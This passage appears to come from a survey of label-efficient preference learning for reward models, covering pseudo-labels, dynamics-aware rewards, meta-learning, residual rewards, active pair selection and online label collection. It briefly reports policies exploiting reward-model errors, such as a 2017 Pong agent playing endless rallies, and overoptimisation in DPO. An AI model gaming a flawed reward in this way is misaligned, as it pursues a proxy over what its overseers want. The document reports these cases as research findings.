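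VOTP gets its pseudo-labels from a separate video model, pretrained on clips of everyday human activities. The video model turns each clip into a list of numbers, and an algorithm called optimal transport then matches labelled clips to unlabelled ones. It spreads each labelled clip's weight over the unlabelled clips so that the total mismatch is as small as possible and every unlabelled clip receives an equal share. Suppose a person preferred clip 1 to clip 2, and C and D are an unlabelled pair. If C matches clip 1 and D matches clip 2, this counts in favour of C. If the match is the other way round, it counts in favour of D. VOTP adds up this evidence over all the labelled pairs:

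$$S(C, D) = \sum_{i,j} R_{ij}\,(\mu_{iC}\,\mu_{jD} - \mu_{iD}\,\mu_{jC})$$

R is 1 if clip i beat clip j, −1 if it lost and 0 if nobody compared them, and μ is the strength of each match. The original uses the opposite sign for R, so its score is positive when D is better. VOTP keeps a pseudo-label only if the score is far enough from zero.

The video model never trains on the pseudo-labels, so errors in the reward model cannot feed back into them, though the video model's own biases can still affect them. Luu and colleagues report that without pseudo-labels, they needed 50 to 100 labels on locomotion tasks and about 1,000 on manipulation tasks to match a policy trained on the true reward. VOTP needed fewer on every task they examined except one of the walker datasets, and ten were enough for opening a door. On a real robot arm, with five to ten human labels per task, VOTP succeeded in 8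 of 10 attempts at one task and 7 of 10 at another, compared with 5 of 10 using the labels alone, but ten attempts are too few to establish much.

Researchers have also used pseudo-labels with language models. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 method that repeatedly labels preference pairs without human annotators and keeps only the confident cases. *GRAM-R$^2$* (2025) uses pseudo-labels to train reward models that reason before they judge. Its authors believed they were the first to apply self-training to reward models, although SURF had already done something very similar for simulated robots.

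### Learning how the environment behaves

Unlabelled behaviour also contains information about what each action leads to, which is easier to learn than which outcomes people prefer. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced REED, a method that uses this information. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues published the full version as *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024).

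In REED, a network encodes the current state and action as a list of numbers, and a simple layer learns to predict the encoding of the next state from it. This prediction task uses all of the agent's experience, labelled or not. A linear head on the same encoding learns the reward from the labels. Two actions with similar consequences should get similar encodings, so a label on one also informs the score of the other. This resembles adding a scoring head to a pretrained language model, except that the pretraining data is the agent's own experience.

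The distillation variant trains each prediction to be similar to the true next state. The contrastive variant also trains it to be closer to the true next state than to other states in the same batch.

Metcalf and colleagues report that REED with 50 labels performs as well as existing methods with 500. Their results for three locomotion tasks, with labels from an oracle, only partly support this. A score of 1 means that the policy's average return over the course of training equals that of a policy trained on the true reward.

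| Task | PEBBLE, 500 labels | PEBBLE, 50 | SURF, 50 | REED distillation, 50 | REED contrastive, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Quadruped | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Cheetah | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The tenfold saving in labels holds for the quadruped with one variant and roughly holds for the walker. For the cheetah, 50 labels with REED fell short of 500 with PEBBLE, although scores varied a lot between runs. The abstracts of both versions give 83% for REED on the quadruped task, but the 2024 table gives 65%. The 83% in that table is for Meta-Reward-Net, a competing method that adjusts the reward model based on how well the policy performs.

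A control experiment suggests that knowledge of dynamics matters. Metcalf and colleagues gave PEBBLE a different extra training task, based on altered images. With 50 labels on the walker, this version did hardly better than plain PEBBLE, and REED did better than both.

REED works less well when consecutive observations look almost the same, as they do when a robot arm moves slowly over a table. On both manipulation tasks in the main comparison, the distillation variant collapsed. Its network learned to give every state the same encoding, which makes the next state's encoding perfectly predictable but gives the reward model no information. The contrastive variant avoided this, but its advantage was smaller. On a button-pressing task, it scored 0.49 with 2,500 labels, while PEBBLE scored 0.37 with 2,500 and 0.66 with 10,000.

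The same experiments are also an independent test of SURF. It helped on all three locomotion tasks with 50 labels, but with 500 labels on the cheetah task it scored 0.56 against PEBBLE's 0.86. Averaged over several tasks, label counts and simulated labellers, some of which made mistakes, SURF scored 0.54, PEBBLE 0.53 and contrastive REED 0.68.

### Transfer from other tasks and other users

A robot that has learned to open windows and drawers should need fewer labels to learn to open a door. Hejna and Sadigh used meta-learning to prepare a reward model for this kind of transfer. Ordinary pretraining would look for weights ψ that fit all the earlier tasks at once. Meta-learning looks for weights that fit each task well after a small adjustment to that task's labels:

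$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta\, \nabla_\psi \sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi L(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\big)$$

D_i is the set of labels for earlier task i, L is the cross-entropy loss, and α and β are step sizes. The inner expression takes one learning step on task i. The outer one changes the starting point, ψ, to lower the loss after that step. On a new task, the reward model begins at ψ and adapts to the first few labels. Each time more labels arrive, it returns to ψ and adapts again to all the labels collected so far, which worked better than continuing to train the previous version.

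Hejna and Sadigh tested their method on six new tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. With a twentieth of the labels that PEBBLE had used, it reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of them. An oracle supplied these labels and the 1.5 million for the earlier tasks (6,000 for each of 250 variations on ten tasks). People working at the 2017 speed would need about 1,500 hours to provide those 1.5 million. The method therefore saves labeling for someone who already has reward functions or labels for related tasks. Someone who had to collect them by hand would need to use the method on many new tasks before it saved any labeling overall.

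Hejna and Sadigh also ran small tests with people. Four users each gave 48 labels to teach a simulated arm to reach a hidden target, and all four got better results with the pretrained reward model than with PEBBLE. Performance began to fall when a user's choices agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time. The retest figures for chatbot responses imply an accuracy of about 80%, so if people are about as accurate on tasks like this one, they would be only slightly above that threshold.

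Transfer can also hurt a reward model. On a door-closing task, PEBBLE made progress from human labels by slamming the arm into the door, which is a valid solution. The pretrained reward model steered the agent towards grasping the handle first, as the earlier tasks had required. Hejna and Sadigh expect starting from scratch to work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones.

More recent work applies the idea to people instead of tasks. A single chatbot user will not provide thousands of labels, but users' tastes overlap. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) treats each user's reward as a weighted sum of J shared base reward functions:

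$$r_{\text{user}}(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j\, \phi_j(x, y)$$

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. The base functions φ are trained on many users' preferences, so a new user's labels only have to determine the J weights. The researchers tested this with 40 labels per user on data derived from PRISM, a collection of individual people's ratings of chatbot answers. The reward model ranked responses more accurately when the base functions were trained on more data and when they used a larger network.

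A larger number of base functions, J, can describe more kinds of taste but leaves more weights to estimate from the same 40 labels. By the bound for linear rewards, going from 5 to 20 functions would roughly double the error in a user's estimated reward. The researchers suggest choosing J by checking how many independent patterns account for most of the variation in the preference data. A user whose tastes do not fit any combination of the base functions would gain little from this method, however many labels they gave.

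### Correcting a rough reward

Engineers can often write a reward that is roughly right. For a robot that has to press a button, they might penalise the distance between its hand and the button. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep such a formula as a "prior" reward r₀ and use the labels only to learn a correction:

$$r(s, a) = r_0(s, a) + r'(s, a, r_0(s, a))$$

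The correction r′ is a small neural network that takes the prior reward as one of its inputs. Training works as before, except that the Bradley–Terry formula uses the sum of the prior reward and r′. The prior reward guides the agent from the first step, so the early clips show it attempting something relevant, which should also make them easier to judge.

Cao and colleagues tried three kinds of prior: short hand-written formulas, reward functions written by the language model GPT-5, and rewards learned from 50 demonstrations. In the standard set-up for manipulation tasks, an oracle provides 50 labels every 5,000 steps, or 5,000 labels over a full run. With five labels at a time instead of 50, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the residual method stayed at 85% or more with a hand-written or GPT-5 prior. Nearly all of the experiments used simulated labels, though a small test with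 five volunteers also favoured the residual method.

The prior also offers some protection against bad labels. On a button-pressing task with 10% of labels reversed, the success rate was 16% without a prior and 99% with the hand-written one. At 15% reversed, these figures fell to 2% and 46%. Agents trained only on the prior succeeded at most 60% of the time.

How the prior enters the model makes a large difference. Cao and colleagues first pretrained a reward model on demonstrations and then fine-tuned the same network on preferences, but success stalled at 20%. It reached 100% when they left the demonstration reward unchanged and learned a correction to it. They attribute the difference to the sudden change of training objective during fine-tuning, which can destabilise a network that has to learn both objectives.

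Bad priors did surprisingly little harm. The method still reached 100% success when Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of a hand-written prior, because the correction can learn to treat low prior values as good. It also coped with random priors. However, Cao and colleagues scale the prior to a standard deviation of one and keep the correction between −1 and 1, so the labels cannot reverse the order of two moments whose prior rewards differ by more than two standard deviations.

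The demonstration prior gave the weakest results on manipulation tasks where the agent received exact positions as input. It gave no useful guidance in situations the demonstrations had not covered, and it worked poorly when labels arrived in small batches. On two manipulation tasks where the agent received images instead, it did best of the three, probably because the policy could reuse the image encoder trained on the demonstrations. GPT-5's rewards worked very well for manipulation but led to slower learning than the hand-written rewards on a locomotion task.

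Adding a prior also improved SURF and Meta-Reward-Net, so developers can combine some of these methods. The savings will not simply multiply, though. SURF's factor of six and the meta-learning factor of 20 are both relative to PEBBLE, but on different tasks, and some of the gains probably overlap.

### Asking for more than a comparison

A choice between two options conveys at most one bit of information. A ranking of three responses can convey up to 2.6 bits, and a rating from 1 to 10 up to 3.3, if people can give them reliably. Ranking text responses also takes less reading per comparison. In the project behind *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, annotators read three responses to produce three comparisons, while separate pairs would have required reading six.

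Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of feedback across ten simulated environments, mostly locomotion and driving. All of the feedback was synthetic:

- For a rating, a program scored a clip from 1 to 10 according to its true return.
- For a comparison, it picked the clip with the higher return and skipped pairs that were nearly equal.
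- For a demonstration, a policy trained on the true reward performed the task, and the reward model learned to prefer this to random behaviour.
- For a correction, the same kind of expert started from the beginning of a poor clip and did better. The reward model learned to prefer the new version.
- For a description, the program grouped similar moments and gave the average true reward of each group.
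- For a descriptive comparison, it stated which of two such groups was better.

Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions and descriptive comparisons generally did best, though demonstrations did best on a swimming task. When Metz and colleagues added noise, descriptions lost the least accuracy, while ratings and comparisons lost more.

These results do not directly show how much a developer would save, because each dataset contained 10,000 items regardless of feedback type, and a person needs much longer to demonstrate a movement than to choose between two clips. The descriptions also gave the reward model numerical averages of the true reward, which probably explains part of their advantage. No person could supply such averages for thousands of groups of joint positions.

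Using all six types of feedback together had mixed results. Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each type and averaged the models' scores. One version gave less weight to uncertain models. On one running task, the combination matched the best single type. On a walking task, it did no better than the six types did on average, and preliminary tests suggested that a well-chosen subset would work better than the full set.

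## Choosing which comparisons to have labelled

Another way to save labels is to choose the comparisons carefully. Ten responses to one prompt already make 45 possible pairs, so developers can nearly always produce more pairs than they can afford to label. Active selection means asking people only about the pairs whose labels should teach the reward model most. In its simplest form, it works from a fixed pool of unlabelled pairs:

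1. Train a reward model on a small random set of labelled pairs.
2. Use a selection rule to score the pairs in the pool, or a random sample of them.
3. Send the highest-scoring pairs to labellers.
4. Retrain the reward model on all the labels, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Researchers compare every rule with random selection, which takes no computation and gives a varied sample. It has proved surprisingly difficult to beat.

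### The main selection rules

One simple and widely used rule, uncertainty sampling, selects pairs for which the predicted probability p of choosing A is closest to one half. These are the pairs with the highest entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.47 bits at p = 0.9. The rule needs only one reward model, but a prediction near one half can have two causes. The reward model may not have learned which response people prefer, or it may have learned that people are split. More labels reduce the first kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, but not the second, called aleatoric.

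An ensemble can help to separate the two. Researchers train several reward models on the same task, each with a different random starting point or a different resample of the labels. The members should agree where the labels have settled the matter and differ elsewhere. For N members with predictions p₁ to p_N and average p̄, the disagreement rule selects the pair with the highest variance:

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}(p_m - \bar p)^2$$

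Expected information gain measures how many bits the answer should reveal about which member is right:

$$IG = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} H(p_m)$$

H(p̄) is the total uncertainty about the answer. The average of the members' own entropies is the uncertainty that would remain if someone revealed the correct member, so subtracting it removes the part that comes from people disagreeing with each other. This rule is often called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement).

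D-optimal design comes from classical statistics and applies to rewards that are a weighted sum of features. Let x be the difference in features between the two responses. Each label adds p(1 − p)xxᵀ to the Fisher information matrix F, and the rule selects the pairs that make the determinant of F as large as possible. This shrinks the volume of the region that contains the plausible weights. The effect of one more label is

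$$\det\left(F + p(1-p)\,xx^{\top}\right) = \det(F)\left[1 + p(1-p)\,x^{\top}F^{-1}x\right]$$

The term xᵀF⁻¹x is large when the existing labels contain little information about this combination of features. For a neural network, researchers usually apply the formula to the last layer's features. If the uncertainty about the weights is roughly normally distributed, half the logarithm of the bracket approximates the information gain, so the two rules should select similar comparisons for linear rewards.

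Coverage rules ignore the predictions and spread the labels over the feature space. One version looks for the set S that leaves no pair in the pool far from a selected one:

$$\min_{S}\;\max_{i}\;\min_{j\in S}\;\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert$$

### A worked example

Suppose that an ensemble of four reward models has scored three candidate pairs:

- **Tone:** the same advice in a formal and a chatty style. The labels already include many pairs like this, and people split evenly on them.
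- **Detail:** a short answer and a long one, on a subject where the labels so far are few and conflicting.
- **Poem:** two poems, when hardly any of the labelled pairs contain poetry.

The table gives each pair's score under four rules, with the highest in bold. The D-optimal score is p̄(1 − p̄) times xᵀF⁻¹x, and the example assumes values of 0.1, 0.6 and 4 for xᵀF⁻¹x.

| Pair | Predictions of the four members | Entropy | Variance | Information gain | D-optimal score |
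|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 0.48, 0.50, 0.50, 0.52 | **1.00** | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.025 |
| Detail | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.99 | **0.0725** | **0.23** | 0.15 |
| Poem | 0.88, 0.90, 0.90, 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.0002 | 0.0016 | **0.36** |

Uncertainty sampling selects the tone pair, although its label would barely change how credible each ensemble member is. Suppose all four members start at 25% credibility. If the person chooses the first response, Bayes' rule adjusts each member's credibility in proportion to the probability it gave that choice. For the tone pair, the credibilities become 24%, 25%, 25% and 26%. For the detail pair, they become 6%, 17%, 33% and 44%, so a single label makes one member much less credible.

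The earlier result that labels on even pairs carry the most information still holds here, since a label on the tone pair measures the difference in reward as precisely as one label can. But the ensemble's members already agree that the difference is close to zero, so measuring it again changes little.

D-optimal design selects the poem pair, and so would a coverage rule, because the labelled pairs include almost nothing like it. The four ensemble members make similar predictions for the poems, so rules that rely only on the ensemble would miss such a pair, even though the members may all be applying a pattern learned from prose.

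If comparisons are labelled in batches and the pool contains 50 near-copies of the detail pair, the disagreement rule sends all 50 to labellers, though the first few answers might be enough. The determinant partly corrects for this because repeated labels raise it by less. One label on the poem pair raises it by 36%, and a second label on an identical pair raises it by another 26%.

### Tests in control tasks

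Christiano and colleagues used the disagreement rule with an ensemble of three reward models. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept those on which the models' predictions varied most. To test the rule, they repeated the training with randomly chosen pairs, using 700 synthetic labels for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game. They describe the rule as a crude approximation and report that it made performance worse on some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, conclude from the same results that it improved performance on about three quarters of the tasks. Each result averages only three to five runs, so some of the differences in either direction could be chance.

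*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from simulated preferences, compares more rules by running PEBBLE ten times with each on one task, teaching a four-legged robot to walk. Disagreement and entropy both led to better walking than random selection. Coverage did no better than random and took longer to compute. A hybrid, which shortlisted uncertain pairs and then spread its choices among them, did worse than uncertainty alone.

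One of the benchmark's simulated labellers calls two clips a tie when their rewards are nearly equal. The uncertainty rules produced more of these ties than the other rules, yet the robot learned more under them, so a tie is evidently useful when the reward model did not predict one.

Entropy's good result may depend on the labeller. An oracle always labels a given comparison the same way, so a prediction near one half must mean the reward model has more to learn. With human labels, many such predictions would be correct because people disagree. The comparison also covers only one robot, and the 2017 results suggest that the rules could easily rank differently on another task.

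### An early null result in language

Gleave and Irving tested selection on an existing collection of 92,858 human-labelled comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They gave the algorithm a pair's label only after it had chosen that pair. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 pairs at random and chose one, until it had 4,096 labels.

One study tested uncertainty sampling, ensemble variance and Thompson sampling, which picks an ensemble member at random and selects the candidate that this member scores highest. Over five runs, none of the three produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection.

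Gleave and Irving think uncertainty sampling failed because it favoured pairs on which people disagree, like the tone pair above. People agreed about some summaries and were almost evenly divided on others, and this variation could hide the differences in what the reward model had yet to learn.

Ensemble variance should not have this problem, so they looked for another cause. They trained a reward model on the full dataset and used its predicted probabilities to generate new labels. They then knew the true preference probability for every pair and could check whether the ensemble disagreed most where its predictions were most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match. It rose only modestly with more ensemble members or larger models.

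Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar. Each member started from the same pretrained language model, with its own random final layer and its own resample of the labels. If they are right, staying close to a pretrained model, which reduces the number of labels needed, also makes it harder to save labels by choosing comparisons according to uncertainty, because the members have few differences from which to estimate it.

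They also note that replaying old labels may understate how much selection helps, because the algorithm could only choose among existing summaries. It might have learned more from new pairs written for the purpose.

### Avoiding redundant pairs

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, identified redundancy as another cause of failure. Retraining after every label is too slow for language models, so developers select hundreds of pairs at once using the same reward model. When Melo and colleagues used information gain to select batches, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct.

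Their method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for variety:

$$\text{score}(x, A, B) = IG(x, A, B) + \beta\, H(\text{selected prompts} \cup \{x\})$$

Here x is the prompt, β sets the size of the bonus, and H is the entropy of the selected prompts in the language model's feature space. To calculate the bonus, the algorithm finds the distance from each prompt to its k-th nearest neighbour in the whole collection. It then counts how many prompts within that distance it has already selected. The bonus is high for a prompt in a sparse region with few selected neighbours. After each choice, the algorithm updates the counts for nearby prompts, which takes little computation. The information gains stay fixed until the batch is full.

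Melo and colleagues tested this on the same Reddit labels, with an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict people's choices equally well. On summaries of news articles, which none of the training labels covered, it needed 68% fewer. Selecting by information gain alone again did no better than random selection on the Reddit posts, though it helped on the news articles.

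The Reddit results hardly changed with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. BAL-PM saved 31–33% of the labels, and information gain alone still did not help. Using a larger pretrained model therefore does not seem to solve the problem Gleave and Irving found.

These percentages make the improvement in prediction look larger than it was. Between 2,000 and 24,000 labels, the average log-likelihood on the Reddit test set changed by only a few hundredths. When a learning curve is this flat, a slightly better reward model corresponds to a large reduction in the number of labels needed. Melo and colleagues did not train policies on their reward models. They warn that the bonus could favour nonsensical prompts, because these may lie far from everything else in the feature space.

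### Comparing eight rules

*Reviving The Classics* reports a broader comparison, with labels from gold reward models instead of people. It covers two parts of Anthropic's preference data and three language models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. In each round, the algorithm drew 500 prompts and selected between 125 and 1,000 pairs from a pool of candidates. The eight rules were:

- random selection;
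- uncertainty sampling;
- the largest predicted difference in reward;
- D-optimal design within each batch;
- D-optimal design that also counts earlier labels;
- the same kind of determinant without the p(1 − p) term;
- a version of information gain for whole batches;
- a coreset rule, which looks for a small set of pairs that would give nearly the same reward model as the full pool.

The two D-optimal rules performed best. Their reward models ranked new responses more accurately, chose better responses from sets of 500, and varied less between runs. Leaving out the p(1 − p) term made the results worse, which suggests that the rule needs both to choose varied comparisons and to avoid those with an obvious winner.

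Smaller batches improved the D-optimal rules further. Retraining the small network that scored the responses took a few minutes, so a developer could do it often.

Comparing responses to different prompts also made most rules more efficient, and it helped uncertainty sampling the most. This finding may not hold for human labellers. A gold reward model scores each response separately, so it can compare a recipe with tax advice as easily as it compares two recipes. A person would probably find the first comparison harder and answer it less consistently.

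### Width and location

D-optimal design reduces uncertainty about the reward as a whole. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this is inefficient for predicting which response people prefer. They make the same objection to G-optimal design, which minimises the largest prediction variance over all pairs. Both criteria depend on how wide the confidence intervals are, but not on where they lie relative to zero.

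Suppose that the estimated difference in reward is 2.0 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first interval lies entirely above zero, so the preferred response is already clear. The second includes zero, so either response could still be better. A rule based on width would nevertheless select the first pair for labelling, because its interval is three times as wide.

Zhao and Jun therefore select the pair with the largest remaining uncertainty:

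$$RU = D - |\hat\Delta|$$

D is half the width of the interval and Δ̂ is the estimated difference in reward. In the example, RU is −0.5 for the wide interval and 0.3 for the narrow one. The rule combines the criterion used in uncertainty sampling, how close the pair is, with the one used in D-optimal design, how poorly the pair has been measured.

They prove that the gain can be large in a simple case with d pairs, each depending on a separate weight. The true difference in reward is 1 for every pair but one, where it is a small number ε. A rule based on width shares the labels almost evenly, so every pair receives about 1/ε² labels, although only the close pair needs that many, and the total is about d/ε². The new rule stops labelling a pair once its interval no longer includes zero, and needs about d + 1/ε² labels in total. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, this is 200 labels instead of 10,000,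 ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Real pairs share features, so a label on one also helps with others, which should make the advantage much smaller. Zhao and Jun tested the rule by replaying human labels from Anthropic's preference data, with a linear reward head on a frozen language model. Over 50 runs with batches of 50 labels, the reward head predicted choices more accurately when trained on labels selected by this rule than by random selection or four other rules. D-optimal design did well early and then improved slowly. Uncertainty sampling started poorly but had nearly caught up by the end.

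They also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and judged the choices with two larger reward models. The new rule did best on average, but its lead over D-optimal design was smaller than over some of the other rules, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

The case for this rule depends on the goal. Policy training needs the size of a reward difference as well as its direction, and an interval of 2.0 ± 1.5 leaves the size very uncertain. Mistakes on near-ties also do little harm to a policy, because the two responses are almost equally good. Zhao and Jun leave open how reward model accuracy translates into a better policy.

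In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had the most success with the opposite kind of pair, two responses with a large predicted difference in quality. They wanted a dataset for both fine-tuning language models and training reward models, and used a language model as the labeller. For each prompt, they collected responses from a pool of 30 language models and chose a pair from these. Selecting pairs this way produced better fine-tuned models and reward models than choosing the most uncertain pair. It matched or beat existing datasets with as little as a sixth of the annotations.

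In *Reviving The Classics*, selecting the largest predicted difference did worse than D-optimal design. One possible reason is that the responses in each experiment came from a single language model, so they probably differed less in quality than responses from 30 models. Melikidze and colleagues also took uncertainty into account in their selection rules, using either random draws from the plausible rewards or the most optimistic estimate of the difference.

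Selecting which pairs to label may help less when the policy produces new pairs as it trains. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain over random selection in that setting, and its selection rule made each cycle take about 20 times as long.

### Better uncertainty estimates and crowd-sourced labels

If poor uncertainty estimates caused some of these failures, better estimates might make information gain more useful. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested this idea on control tasks with their method, PreferenceEKF.

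The method uses an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that engineers use to track a moving object from noisy measurements. Here the filter tracks the weights of the reward model, and each label serves as a measurement. A full description of the uncertainty would need an entry for every pair of weights, which is too many for a large network. PreferenceEKF therefore works with a smaller set of directions:

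1. Train the reward model briefly on eight labelled pairs and record how its weights change.
2. Find the 200 directions that account for most of this change, and let the weights vary only along them.
3. Describe the uncertainty along these directions with a normal distribution.
4. Draw 100 sets of weights from the distribution, and use their predictions to find the pair with the highest information gain.
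5. After each label, shift the distribution in proportion to the difference between the label and the prediction, and narrow it. Then return to step 4.

Zhou and Biyik compared this with four other ways of estimating uncertainty. The twelve tasks included walking robots, a hand twirling a pen and mazes. Each method was limited to 60 labels, for pairs of clips selected from a pool of 150,000 pairs. A program drew the labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities, and 5–15% of them favoured the clip with the lower true reward.

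The table shows how much selecting pairs by information gain instead of at random improved each method's score. The score is based on how well the reward model predicted labels on new pairs, averaged over training.

| Method | How it represents uncertainty | Gain over random | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace | A normal distribution around the trained weights | 0.04 | 0.011 |
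| Last-layer sampling | Many samples of the final layer's weights | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | A normal distribution along 200 directions | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | Switching off random parts of one network | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active selection clearly helped three of the five methods, but the gain for PreferenceEKF was not statistically significant. With active selection, PreferenceEKF predicted labels better than the ensemble, Laplace and dropout, and about as well as last-layer sampling. Since it did nearly as well with random pairs, most of this advantage must come from how it fits the reward model to the labels. It also ran in 12 minutes, compared with 13 hours for last-layer sampling.

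The choice of rule also mattered. When Zhou and Biyik repeated the experiment with disagreement and entropy, neither rule improved on random selection for the two strongest methods, PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling. Despite the differences between the reward models, policies trained on the actively learned ones performed about equally well, and they matched or fell slightly short of policies trained on the true reward.

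Zhou and Biyik then replaced the program's labels with crowdworkers' labels from an earlier project. None of the five methods predicted these labels well, and none did better with active selection than with random pairs.

They attribute this to the mix of annotators. If some people prefer a fast robot and others a steady one, the labels support two different reward functions. PreferenceEKF is designed for a single annotator and describes the plausible weights with a single normal distribution, which has only one peak.

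The single peak cannot be the whole explanation, because an ensemble does not have that restriction and also gained nothing from selection. All five methods assume that one reward function lies behind every label, which would be false for a mixture of annotators. Information gain would then favour pairs that distinguish between reward functions, none of which describes the whole crowd. Careless answers could also have caused the failure, as could crowdworkers using criteria that the reward model's features capture poorly. Repeating the test with labels from one person would show how much of the failure comes from disagreement between annotators.

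## Collecting labels while the policy is trained

The selection rules above mostly choose from an existing pool of pairs. If the starting policy wrote every response in the pool, even a perfect rule can only select the kinds of response that policy writes. Online collection gathers labels on the current policy's outputs during training, so the pool changes as the policy improves.

### Why labels on current outputs are worth more

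Suppose people like answers that include a worked example, but the starting policy writes one in only 1 of every 1,000 responses. A set of 1,000 pairs labelled before training contains about two such answers, too few to show which worked examples are good. If the reward model happens to score them highly, training will make them common anyway. When one response in five includes a worked example, another 1,000 pairs sampled from the policy would contain about 400 such responses, and about 40 pairs would compare one worked example with another.

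Collecting labels during training also helps correct errors in the reward model. When the policy learns to exploit an error, the resulting responses appear in the next batch, people reject them, and the reward model learns to score them lower. Labels gathered beforehand cannot do this because the policy has not produced those responses yet. In 2017, a Pong agent learned to play endless rallies because its reward model was trained only on labels gathered beforehand.

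Training without a separate reward model does not prevent overoptimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) traces overoptimisation in methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) to the same mismatch. The policy learns from the starting model's responses but has to generate its own, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model becomes too weak once the policy has moved far from it.

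*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why the benefit can build up. With large enough batches, each update brings the policy closer to the best one, so its responses cover the best policy's behaviour more thoroughly. Training on the next batch of labels then leaves a smaller error, even if the policy never explores deliberately.

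Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training in 2024. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey that summarises their results, online training gave higher win rates, and larger models did not close the gap. Policies trained offline were better at telling good responses from bad ones but worse at writing good ones.

Responses from a stronger model are sometimes more useful than the policy's own. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had received little training after pretraining improved more from pairs written by the much larger Qwen2.5-72B than from its own. For two models with more thorough instruction training, their own responses worked better. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports another exception, in which Zephyr-7B improved from pairs written by a Llama model.

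The best source of responses also depends on the task. In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), the policy's own responses helped most with mathematics and coding, while other models' responses helped with creative writing and personal recommendations. A mixture did better than either source alone. A weak policy may rarely write a response worth learning from, so a developer might reasonably begin with a stronger model's outputs and switch to online collection later.

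### Offline, periodic and online collection

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares three schedules for collecting labels. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open language model. The researchers grouped 200,000 training prompts into batches of 64 and collected one label per prompt.

- In offline collection, the starting policy writes all the responses. The researchers fit a reward model to all the labels and then train the policy on it.
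- In periodic collection, they work in rounds of 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. After each round they train a new reward model and a new policy on everything collected so far, and the new policy writes the next round's responses.
- In online collection, they adjust both models after every batch of 64 labels, and the updated policy writes the next batch.

Shorter rounds make periodic collection more effective, but every round trains both models from scratch, so the amount of computing rises quickly. Online collection avoids this retraining by adjusting the existing models. As 200,000 labels are collected online, the policy that writes the responses changes more than 3,000 times, compared with seven times under the periodic schedule.

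Online collection is harder to organise with human labellers, because training has to wait for each batch. At a minute per label, 64 annotators working in parallel could supply 20,000 labels in a little over five hours, but only if all of them stayed on call and kept pace. A contract that delivers data over six weeks, like the one Lambert describes, suits offline or periodic collection better.

### Finding the most informative pair

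Asghari and colleagues combined online updates with a rule for choosing pairs. Their full algorithm processes each batch as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, which makes 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. The reward model makes 100 separate predictions of which response in each pair a person would prefer.
3. For each prompt, the algorithm sends the pair with the most varied predictions for labelling.
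4. The 64 new labels update the reward model.
5. The reward model's scores update the policy, and the next batch begins.

The 100 predictions come from an epistemic neural network, a network designed to estimate the uncertainty of its predictions. The reward model has one backbone, which starts as a copy of the policy, and a main head that produces the scores for training. It also has 100 extra heads, used only to measure uncertainty. Because they share the backbone, they add less than 5% to the number of weights.

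Each extra head adds the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the labels. The trained network can compensate for the random one on familiar kinds of response, so the heads make similar predictions there, but on unfamiliar kinds the random networks still make the predictions differ. Gleave and Irving had suspected that their ensemble members were too similar to reveal uncertainty, and fixed random networks are one way to keep members different.

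The selection rule is the disagreement rule from the previous section, applied to the responses for one prompt. One test prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." A label on the second pair would help show which answer is right, while a label on the first would mostly show which wording the labeler prefers.

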